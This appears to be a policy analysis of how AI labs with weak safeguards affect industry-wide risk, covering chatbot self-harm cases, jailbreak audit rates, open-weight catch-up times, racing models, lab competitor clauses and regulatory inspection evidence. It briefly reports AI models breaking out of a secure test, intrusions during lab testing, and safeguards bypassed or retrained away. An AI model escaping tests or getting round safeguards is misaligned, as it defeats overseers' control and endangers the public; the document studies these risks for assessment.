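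ChatGPT would face more of these cases than its competitors even if it were equally safe, because more people use it. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. At the same rate, a chatbot with 8 million weekly users would have 12,000 such people.

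To separate the effect of use from the effect of practice, an assessor can split the harm into three factors:

Conversations that go badly = users × share of users at risk × share of those conversations the chatbot handles badly

Suppose ChatGPT handled 1 percent of these conversations badly and the smaller chatbot 10 percent. ChatGPT would have 12,000 bad conversations a week and the smaller one 1,200, though the smaller one would be ten times as dangerous for each person at risk. Only the share handled badly measures safety practice, and companies rarely publish it.

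Lawsuits per user are a very rough proxy for harm. The eight suits against OpenAI amount to one for every 100 million weekly users. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, had about 20 million monthly users and agreed in January 2026 to settle with families in four states, which is at least one suit for every five million users. That rate is at least 20 times OpenAI's, so it is hard to attribute to user numbers. Worse safety practice might explain it, but Character.AI's product also attracted many teenagers, and families had begun suing the company earlier.

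Direct tests are more useful. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried to get harmful content from four companies' chatbots in conversations designed to wear down their safeguards. The tests covered six kinds of harm, including encouraging children to self-harm. Gemini's consumer app produced harmful content in 67 percent of attempts, ChatGPT's in 38 percent and Meta AI's in 5 percent. Claude, which was tested through Anthropic's interface for software developers, did so in 2 percent.

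ChatGPT was therefore not the worst of these products, which suggests that OpenAI faces so many lawsuits in large part because it has so many users. The results also conflict with the Safety Index, which gave Meta a D- for current harms, one of the lower grades.

These tests are weaker evidence about self-harm alone. Gemini's app produced dangerous content in two of six self-harm attempts, and Meta AI's in none of six. If the two apps were equally safe and two of the 12 attempts succeeded, both successes would be with Gemini's app about 23 percent of the time. Steel and colleagues' tests also used persistent, deliberate attempts to get harmful content, and a chatbot that resists those could still respond badly to someone in distress who is not trying to trick it.

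Everyday harm of this sort also fits the total-effort rule, with each firm's effort weighted by its number of users. But a small product aimed at vulnerable people may deserve attention too, since each user could face a much higher risk.

### Misuse when users can switch models

Hugging Face's defence against the July attack illustrates how easily users can switch models. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that the company's security team first tried a leading American lab's model, but the model's safeguards interfered with the team's work. The team then continued with an open-weight model from Z.ai.

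Someone planning an attack can use an open-weight model instead of a closed one once the open-weight model is good enough for the job. The closed model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available, is then small, and so is the benefit of its safeguards. The weakest-link rule, that protection depends on the least safeguarded model, applies here only among models capable enough to help with the attack.

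Open-weight models' own safeguards offer limited protection. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. DeepSeek has since released newer models, which may refuse more often, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing.

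A leading lab's safeguards therefore delay harm only until an open-weight model catches up. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. For hacking, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). An assessor should use the gap for the ability that could cause the harm, since the general gap is about half as long as the gap for hacking.

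Suppose a closed model gains a new ability that criminals try to use 100 times a month, and its safeguards stop 95 percent of those attempts. After six months, an open-weight model gains the same ability and all the criminals switch to it. Over the first year, 630 of 1,200 attempts succeed, 30 before the switch and 600 after it. Raising the share of attempts the closed model stops from 95 to 99 percent would prevent 24 of those 630, while delaying the open-weight model by one month would prevent 95.

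In practice the switch would be less sudden. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, and some criminals would not know how to set up such a model. The leading labs also keep releasing better models, so their safeguards limit misuse of the newest abilities for a few months at a time, even though they no longer do so for older ones.

### What defenders have to do in that time

For hacking, the main task is to find the software flaws that the new models can exploit and fix them before an open-weight model can exploit them too. If firms kept fixing half of their remaining flaws every 100 days, roughly the pace that Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute reported in 2019, this is how many would still be open when the open-weight model arrived:

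| Time before an open-weight model catches up | If fixes are available on the first day | If fixes take 60 days to develop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 53% | 81% |
| 6.5 months | 25% | 38% |

Even if every fix were ready on the first day, firms would have to fix half of their flaws every 46 days to get down to 5 percent within six and a half months. That is about twice as fast as in 2019. Firms may well be faster now that AI can help them, but the new models also find more flaws. Firms below the security poverty line would probably be the slowest, so automatic updates would help them more than warnings would.

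Labs can lengthen defenders' head start by giving them access to a model before its public release. Two months of early access would extend a head start of six and a half months to eight and a half. Labs also have to let defenders use the relevant abilities, which were unavailable to Hugging Face's team when it needed them. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders a version of its model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Such programmes have to admit defenders quickly, because a defender who gets access after six months has little advantage left.

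For some other kinds of misuse, a few months may not be long enough to prepare a useful defence. Software companies can send an update to millions of computers in a day, but developing a vaccine or training hospital staff takes much longer. In these cases, a safeguard that delays misuse by six months is worth much less unless governments started preparing before the model came out.

### Matching harms to firms

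| Harm | Rule | Firms that matter most | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents while labs test their models | Close to total effort, weighted by possible damage | The most capable labs and the contractors they share | Strong that they happen, weak on how the labs compare |
| Sexualised images of real people | Total effort, weighted by use | Firms with weak safeguards and a large audience | Strong for Grok, with several independent counts and one regulator's finding |
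| Self-harm after conversations with chatbots | Total effort, weighted by users | The most widely used products, and smaller ones that attract vulnerable people | Weak on whether chatbots caused the harm, moderate on differences in safeguards |
| Deliberate misuse of a dangerous ability | Weakest link among capable models | Developers of the best open-weight models, and any capable lab with weak safeguards | Moderate on the time gap, weak on how many attackers switch |

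Reported accidents are weak evidence for comparing labs because the labs that look hardest find the most. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find its first three incidents, and the two affected organisations it had been able to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August, after a far larger search. Without those searches, Anthropic would have appeared to have had no such incidents.

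Labs that score lower on the Future of Life Institute's Safety Index tend to disclose less. The Winter 2025 edition found major gaps in what the five lowest-scoring companies published about their risk assessments. Such differences in disclosure could greatly distort incident counts. Suppose a careful lab has four incidents and finds and publishes all of them, while a careless lab has ten, finds two and publishes one. The careful lab would appear to have four times as many incidents as the careless one, when it had fewer than half as many.

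An assessor should ask each lab how many test runs it has searched for incidents, how it searched them and whether anyone outside the lab checked the result. If a lab has not searched, the assessor should record its number of incidents as unknown, not zero.

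## How a weak competitor changes what stronger labs do

A laggard can add to risk by leading stronger labs to lower their own standards. A lab that spends three months testing a model may lose customers to a competitor that spends two weeks, and its managers may then decide that one month is enough. Counting incidents by lab misses this effect because any resulting harm comes from the stronger lab's model.

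### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. If the team wins, s is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins.

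A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, explains enmity as how a firm compares a disaster with a rival's victory.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's choice depends on enmity and on its lead over the team in second place, Δ:

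s = Δ/e if the lead is smaller than e, and s = 1 otherwise

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, so winning would be worth just under 0.2 to it. The leader's victory is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the rival, so the rival has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the rival could win with a safety level of just under 0.4. It would get only 0.3 from the leader's victory, so it would overtake and the leader would lose the race. If the lead shrank to 0.1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise to 80 percent.

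In this model, only the team in second place affects the leader's choice, because a team further back would have to give up even more safety to win. A careless lab therefore makes the leader less careful only when its own AI systems are close to the frontier.

Extra teams still matter because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two teams. The table gives the model's average chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1.

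| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

*Racing to the precipice* finds that the race is safest when teams know nothing about capability, their own or their rivals', a result its abstract calls surprising. A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by cutting safety, and stronger teams have to guard against that. In this example, the risk falls a little if teams also know their rivals' capabilities, because a leader that can see it is far ahead can be careful and still win.

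Secrecy does not help in every newer model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, while firms that keep competing need to see whether the other is still holding back.

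*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a game where they could develop AI safely, or faster but unsafely. Falling behind led them to choose the unsafe option. This is only modest evidence about real companies, because people playing a game have much less to lose than a lab does. The racing model also leaves out the commercial benefits of safety, such as customers' trust, which would make a careful leader's position more secure.

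### What the competitor clauses allow

Several labs have written this pressure into their safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the 13 frameworks that companies and research organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to a model's risk relative to competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

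The wording at the three leading labs has changed several times:

| Framework | What the clause allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lowering safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate |
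| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Making its adoption of the framework's protocols depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjusting safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adjusting security levels if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security. The broader February sentence was gone |

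Anthropic went from an exception for emergencies to one for ordinary competition in 13 months. OpenAI attached the most conditions to its exception. It would have to rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

The OpenAI and September 2025 Google DeepMind texts were the latest versions when Williams and colleagues wrote. Anthropic replaced its clause in February 2026, and its current version dates from July 2026.

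Under Meta's definition, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this definition would allow two labs to release equally dangerous models without either being critical, because the catastrophe could happen with either one alone. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

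### Whether matching a weaker rival adds little risk

The labs argue that lowering their own safeguards adds little marginal risk when criminals can already use an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Anthropic argued that the extra risk in its own case would be "small". The argument is correct when the weakest-link rule applies.

According to Williams and colleagues, a lab making this claim must establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the lab's own safeguards would leave total risk about the same.

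Labs struggle to judge how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having confirmed that the model needed them. A lab knows much less about a competitor's model, and may have to rely on announcements that exaggerate its performance or on tests that are not comparable. If the lab overestimates that model, it may lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist yet.

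Companies keep some of their safeguards secret, and outsiders cannot discover all of them by testing how a model behaves. Two labs may also use different methods that work equally well. Competition gives a lab a reason to misjudge its rival as careless, since that conclusion would save it money.

How much a lab's safeguards reduce total deliberate misuse depends on what attackers know about rival models and how easily they can switch. Suppose a well-known lab stops 95 percent of misuse attempts and an equally capable rival stops 20 percent. If 100 attackers all choose the rival, 80 succeed whatever the well-known lab does. But if 40 of them use the well-known lab's model because they haven't heard that the rival's is easier to misuse, 50 succeed, two of them at the well-known lab. If that lab then weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 30 percent of attempts, 76 succeed. The lab would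 still be more protective than its rival, as OpenAI's clause requires, but the clause's condition on overall risk should rule out the change.

Attackers may also combine models with different strengths, so a second weakly protected model can help even those who already use the first.

The argument is much weaker for harms that grow with use, such as bad advice to people thinking of suicide, because a lab that relaxes its safeguards puts its own users at risk too. It also fails for loss of control over an AI system because, as Williams and colleagues point out, each risky model adds to the chance of losing control, and several escaped models could make each other more dangerous.

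Other industries rarely accept this reasoning. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers. They also describe a worker who has spent time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but courts in some places would hold every mine liable.

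Even labs that make no mistakes could gradually increase the danger. If five labs in turn each accept a change that raises total risk by 10 percent, the risk ends up 61 percent higher, though each lab can truthfully call its own contribution small. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster decline, in which one lab abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid a disadvantage. A yearly comparison with the weakest competitor would miss both patterns, because that competitor's safeguards decline too. An assessor should instead compare each lab's safeguards with its own earlier ones.

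### Anthropic's February 2026 policy

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This amounted to a pledge to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, and the competitor clause was an exception to that pledge.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made the policy depend on competitors much more generally. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it was changing its policy in response to a laggard it expected but had not identified.

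Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company could not build some of the strongest protections alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

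The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The plans that do not depend on competitors include:

- maintaining or strengthening its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons
- publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months
- having an outside expert review any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out information needed to judge the risk
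- publishing safety goals and its progress towards them, although it does not treat the goals as hard commitments

A "highly capable" model is one that passes Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. That can mean replacing all of its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI contributing substantially to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. For these models, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the decision to delay depend on competitors:

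| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at this level has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No specific commitment to delay |

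The last row follows from the other two, though the policy doesn't state it. A single laggard near the frontier releases Anthropic from both commitments, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. This resembles the racing model, in which the leader takes full precautions only if its lead is large enough.

Two provisions limit the effect. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but every company has that freedom, and the clarification adds no pledge that outsiders could hold it to.

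### The first test of the policy

These commitments may already apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

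Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how well the model follows human intentions and values. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the next lab is three months behind, a six-week delay halves the lead.

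The delay shows that a leading lab will sometimes slow down without a guarantee that others will do the same. Other parts of the announcement show how much competition limits such restraint. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei wants every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days on its own.

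### The critics and the company's reply

Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier shows that good practice is possible and competitors copy it. Amodei (2026) gives recruitment as an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety or other good practice attracted them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it.

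Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and so encourages others to race. If even the best lab's safety practice is inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, raising competitors to that level does little to make up for the extra speed. He adds that a lab could set an example from second place. In October, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he had taken the company's share filing to mean that it would not slow down alone. The six-week delay partly contradicts that reading.

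Amodei concedes that a company speeds up the field by being ahead, and that it can also set an example from behind, though a less powerful one. He thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants laws that would slow every lab.

The racing model partly supports both sides. A leader with a larger lead can take more precautions, which supports Anthropic's wish to stay ahead. But a new team close to the leader narrows that lead and makes everyone less careful, and Anthropic was once that new team. The disagreement depends largely on whether competitors copy Anthropic's safeguards more than they respond to its speed, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

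### Whether standards have moved up or down

Anthropic's best evidence that it raises other companies' safety standards is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks after its own, and that some companies adopted similar filters to block help with biological weapons. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's influence, but there are other possible causes. Google DeepMind's framework appeared eight months after Anthropic's, in the same month as the AI Seoul Summit, where governments got many companies to promise such frameworks.

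Meta's rise from sixth to fourth in the Safety Index is weaker evidence than it looks, because xAI and Z.ai fell so far that Meta's old score would also have put it fourth.

There is stronger evidence that competitors lead labs to weaken their promises than their practices. Reviewers for the Index criticised all three leading labs for weakening their pledges to pause, and Anthropic named its competitors as a reason for the change. But Anthropic kept its protections against biological misuse, and Williams and colleagues describe what the clauses allow but report no cases in which a lab used one. A pledge to pause affects what a lab does only when its safeguards are not ready, so weakening the pledge could make no visible difference for years and then matter a great deal.

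An assessor can watch for a lab changing its safety practices in response to a weaker competitor. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to publicly acknowledge any such change. If Anthropic relies on comparisons with competitors while the industry's overall risk is high, it has to explain in its risk reports how they affected its decision. Neither requirement would reveal a lab that quietly shortened its testing because a rival was about to release a model, so the assessor should also compare how long each lab tested its successive models.

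## Whether inspection and minimum standards improve the weakest firms

A careful lab would have less reason to relax its safeguards if the law made its weakest competitor keep similar ones. A regulator can attempt this with a mandatory standard, by setting a minimum level of safety practice, finding the firms below it, and making them improve or close.

Minimum standards and inspection can fail at each stage. The regulator can set the minimum too low, or apply it to something that is easy to check but has little to do with the harm. It can miss weak firms because it rarely visits them or because it trusts what they report. It can also find the weak firms and then let them put off fixing their problems, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

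Delay is often the cheaper choice. If postponing a repair saves a firm c dollars a year, the chance of an inspector finding the fault that year is p and the penalty is F, a firm that cares only about money will make the repair when:

p × F > c

Suppose a firm saves $10,000 a year by postponing a repair. If an inspector comes once in ten years on average and always finds the fault, the penalty has to be more than $100,000 to deter the firm. At federal OSHA's staffing, which allows one visit every 191 years, it would have to be more than $1.9 million. Many small firms could not pay that, and a fine larger than everything a firm owns deters it no more than a fine equal to everything it owns. For such firms, the regulator needs the power to stop the work or close the business.

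The effect of inspection is hard to measure because regulators tend to visit the worst firms, so a simple comparison would make inspected firms look more dangerous than the rest. The best studies therefore use cases where the amount of inspection changed for reasons unrelated to the firms' safety.

### Savings banks that lost their supervisors

One such case involved thrifts, American savings banks that mainly made home loans and were supervised by regional Federal Home Loan Banks. In September 1983, the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision division resigned rather than move (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*). Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they were responsible for almost 500 thrifts between them.

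The rules had not changed, and thrifts in these states faced the same requirements as similar thrifts elsewhere, but they had hardly anyone enforcing them. Their risky property lending, as a share of assets, rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points compared with thrifts in other districts, and the gap was over 7 points by the end of 1985. These thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster.

These thrifts' reported capital ratios improved slightly over the same period, but only because they made more use of accounting items such as goodwill. Without those items, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to other thrifts. Someone who relied on the reported ratios would have thought they were becoming safer.

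In early 1986, the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week inspection campaign, and the rise in risk stopped when they arrived. Kandrac and Schlusche checked whether the region's oil boom could explain the results. Commercial banks in the same states had different supervisors and showed no similar increase in risk. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, still took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri.

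Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 extra failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. This estimate is rougher than their other results because they assume that risky lending led to failure as often in this district as elsewhere.

Thrifts with plenty of capital increased their risk about as much as thrifts with little, so supervision had been restraining ordinary firms as well as laggards. The regulator also became slower to close the weakest thrifts. Among thrifts that failed, the odds of having been below the minimum capital requirement a year earlier were about three times as high in this district as elsewhere. Failures in the district also cost more than those elsewhere, by about 30 percentage points of the thrift's assets.

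### Examiners who disagree about the same bank

Inspection is not enough if the examiners are lenient. Most state-chartered American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining the healthier banks every 12 or 18 months. Because the schedule determines which supervisor examines a bank, neither should systematically examine banks when they are in worse condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010.

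Federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades, and 69 percent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal decisions. Federal and state examiners differed most on management, the component that depends most on the examiner's judgement.

Banks also behaved differently under the two supervisors. After a federal examination they held more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits, but their lending grew at the same rate. Some began adjusting their figures in the six months before federal examiners were due, so the ratings probably understate how much stricter the federal examiners were.

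Leniency may have allowed problems to grow. A bank was about 40 percent more likely to become a problem bank if the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. State examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high and where their departments lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs there. They caution that leniency did not vary randomly across states, so other differences between states could have contributed to the failures.

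The study doesn't cover the weakest banks, because only banks rated 1 or 2 take part in the rotation. It is therefore better evidence of how quickly examiners notice that a sound bank is getting worse than of how well they repair a weak one.

### What a visit changes at a workplace

The workplace studies come closer to examining the weakest firms. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones they had not chosen. All were in high-injury industries. Inspected workplaces had about 9 percent fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26 percent.

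The Department of Labor's review of the study rates this evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw but not selected, so they had to compare the selected workplaces with similar ones. The later national study of OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme avoided this problem because OSHA's software had drawn workplaces at random from known lists.

In the national programme, a greater threat of inspection appears not to have reduced injuries on its own. OSHA listed workplaces with injury rates above a cutoff, so a workplace just above it was about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years than one just below. In an appendix to their study, Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces near the cutoff that inspectors did not visit, and found that those just above it had no fewer injuries in the following year than those just below.

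Managers were unlikely to respond to the threat of inspection because OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list, and the cutoff usually changed from year to year. When the researchers included the workplaces that inspectors did visit, those just above the cutoff had about 7 percent fewer serious injuries. Li and Singleton independently used the same cutoff in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2017) and, according to Johnson and colleagues, found effects of similar size.

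Inspectors typically explain a workplace's strengths and weaknesses as well as citing violations, so these studies cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the fines. The advice could matter a lot for firms below the security poverty line, or its equivalent in other industries, whose managers may not know what to fix.

Threats seem to work much better when managers hear about them. In 2009, OSHA began to issue a press release whenever a penalty exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Violations with penalties just above the cutoff should be much like those with penalties just below it, apart from the publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces near the violators on each side of the cutoff.

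After OSHA issued a press release about a penalty, similar workplaces within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement. But compliance improved only in areas with strong unions, probably because bad publicity gave workers there more power to demand changes. A laggard whose workers lack that power may ignore the news. The comparison covered only the three years after each penalty, so it doesn't show whether employers stop paying attention once such press releases become routine.

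### Random and targeted inspection compared

OSHA's programme already selected workplaces partly by targeting and partly at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years and cost OSHA about $3,400. The table applies these averages, and the gains from better targeting that Johnson and colleagues estimated, to 1,000 inspections.

| How OSHA chooses 1,000 workplaces | Serious injuries prevented over five years | Cost to OSHA per injury prevented |
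| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from the high-injury list | 2,400 | $1,420 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 4,560 | $750 |
| Most injuries predicted by a statistical model | 5,040 | $670 |
| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 5,280 | $640 |

Choosing at random from all private workplaces would probably prevent far fewer injuries, because workplaces on OSHA's main list had over five times the average injury rate and those on its second list had about three times the average. If inspections had the same percentage effect everywhere and all workplaces were the same size, 1,000 fully random visits would prevent only about 400 to 800 injuries.

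All these figures depend on the estimate of 2.4 injuries prevented per inspection. Arnold Ventures reports that the analysis the researchers had specified in advance gave only 0.8. With that estimate, the injury numbers in the table would be a third as large, if the relative gains from targeting stayed the same. Inspection would still be good value. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs society about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 injuries would save about 12 times what an inspection costs.

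Three quarters of the gain from the best method comes from looking at four years of injuries, mainly because one year's figures depend a lot on luck. Suppose one workplace has 2, 2, 14 and 2 injuries in four years, and another has 9, 10, 9 and 8. A list based on the third year would rank the first workplace higher, although the second has nearly twice as many injuries overall and an inspector would probably find more to fix there.

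The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, by the same researchers, points out that the workplaces with the worst records won't necessarily improve most after a visit. A regulator could in principle have to choose between visiting laggards and preventing the most harm, but the choice hardly matters here because the last two rows of the table differ by less than 5 percent.

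A regulator still has reason to make some visits at random. Conversable Economist notes that random visits keep all firms a little more alert. They also let the regulator find dangerous firms with clean records and check whether its inspections still work.

### Deadlines for fixing software flaws

A standard is easier to enforce when an inspector doesn't have to visit. In November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which requires federal civilian agencies to fix software flaws that attackers are known to be using. CISA publishes a list of these flaws with a deadline for each. The original deadlines were usually two weeks for new flaws and six months for older ones. If no fix is available, an agency may have to stop using the product.

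Other organisations can use the list too, but the directive does not bind them. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning the internet, reported in 2024 that organisations worldwide missed about 60 percent of the deadlines. It found that federal agencies were over 50 percent more likely than others to meet them.

This is weaker evidence than the bank and workplace studies. Agencies have different budgets and systems from private firms, and an earlier directive already required them to fix serious flaws quickly. A better test would check whether agencies' lead over private firms is larger for flaws on the list than for other flaws. For example, if agencies fix listed flaws in 30 days and private firms take 60, agencies are 30 days faster. But if agencies also fix unlisted flaws 20 days faster, in 50 days rather than 70, only the remaining 10 days could be due to the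 directive.

An assessor can also learn little about the weakest agency from overall averages. To see whether the directive raised the lowest level of performance, the assessor would need the share of deadlines that the slowest agencies met before and after 2021.

### How firms get round a standard

A firm can sometimes escape a strict regulator by choosing another one. Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 after its previous regulators became more critical of its business. Agarwal and colleagues cite this case from the official inquiry into the financial crisis. They also find that banks' choice of which state to enter or move to is related to how lenient that state's examiners are. Laggards have the most to gain from such a move, so a standard that firms can easily escape may not improve the weakest ones.

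A minimum standard can also lead stronger firms to lower their practice to the minimum. Suppose the law sets a minimum of 60 for the five invented firms introduced earlier, which scored between 20 and 80. If only the weakest firm changes, rising to 60, the user-weighted average score rises slightly, to 75. If the three best firms then decide that 60 is good enough, the average falls to 60. The weakest safeguards available to an attacker improve by the same amount in both cases, but ordinary users are worse off in the second.

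There is little direct evidence on how often safer firms relax toward a minimum standard. Johnson and colleagues found no cluster of workplaces reporting injury rates just below OSHA's cutoff, but the cutoff was hard to predict, so firms would have had difficulty aiming for it. Their trial also left out the safer workplaces, which are the ones that might relax. The thrifts' use of accounting items suggests that firms will improve the number a regulator checks when that is easier than improving what the number is supposed to measure. A regulator can make this harder by varying its tests and asking firms to explain any decline from their own earlier practice.

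Minimum standards may also drive small firms out of the market. Required tests that cost $2 million a year would take 20 percent of the revenue of a firm that earns $10 million, but only 0.02 percent for one that earns $10 billion. Closing a small firm raises the industry's lowest level of safety if that firm was the laggard, but if it was a careful firm, the industry loses a good example and a competitor.

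The workplace studies found no effect of inspections on firms' survival, sales or employment. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* likewise reports that banks under closer supervision took less risk without growing more slowly or earning less. These results may not hold for small firms, because the California study left out firms with fewer than ten employees and the bank study looked at the top-ranked banks. Both studies also measured closer enforcement of existing rules, which probably costs a firm less than a demanding new standard would.

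### Which conditions hold for AI labs

These cases suggest four conditions for a standard to reach the weakest firms. Inspectors must be able to observe the practice, they must inspect often enough, the penalty must exceed what a firm saves by delaying, and firms must not be able to switch to a lenient authority.

| Condition | Banks | Workplaces | Federal agencies' software | AI labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
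| Observable practice | Mostly, though banks can dress up their figures | Partly, since injury figures are self-reported | Yes, for known flaws | Partly |
| Frequent inspection | Every 12 to 18 months | Under 1 percent of workplaces a year | Frequent automated scans | Feasible, because there are few labs |
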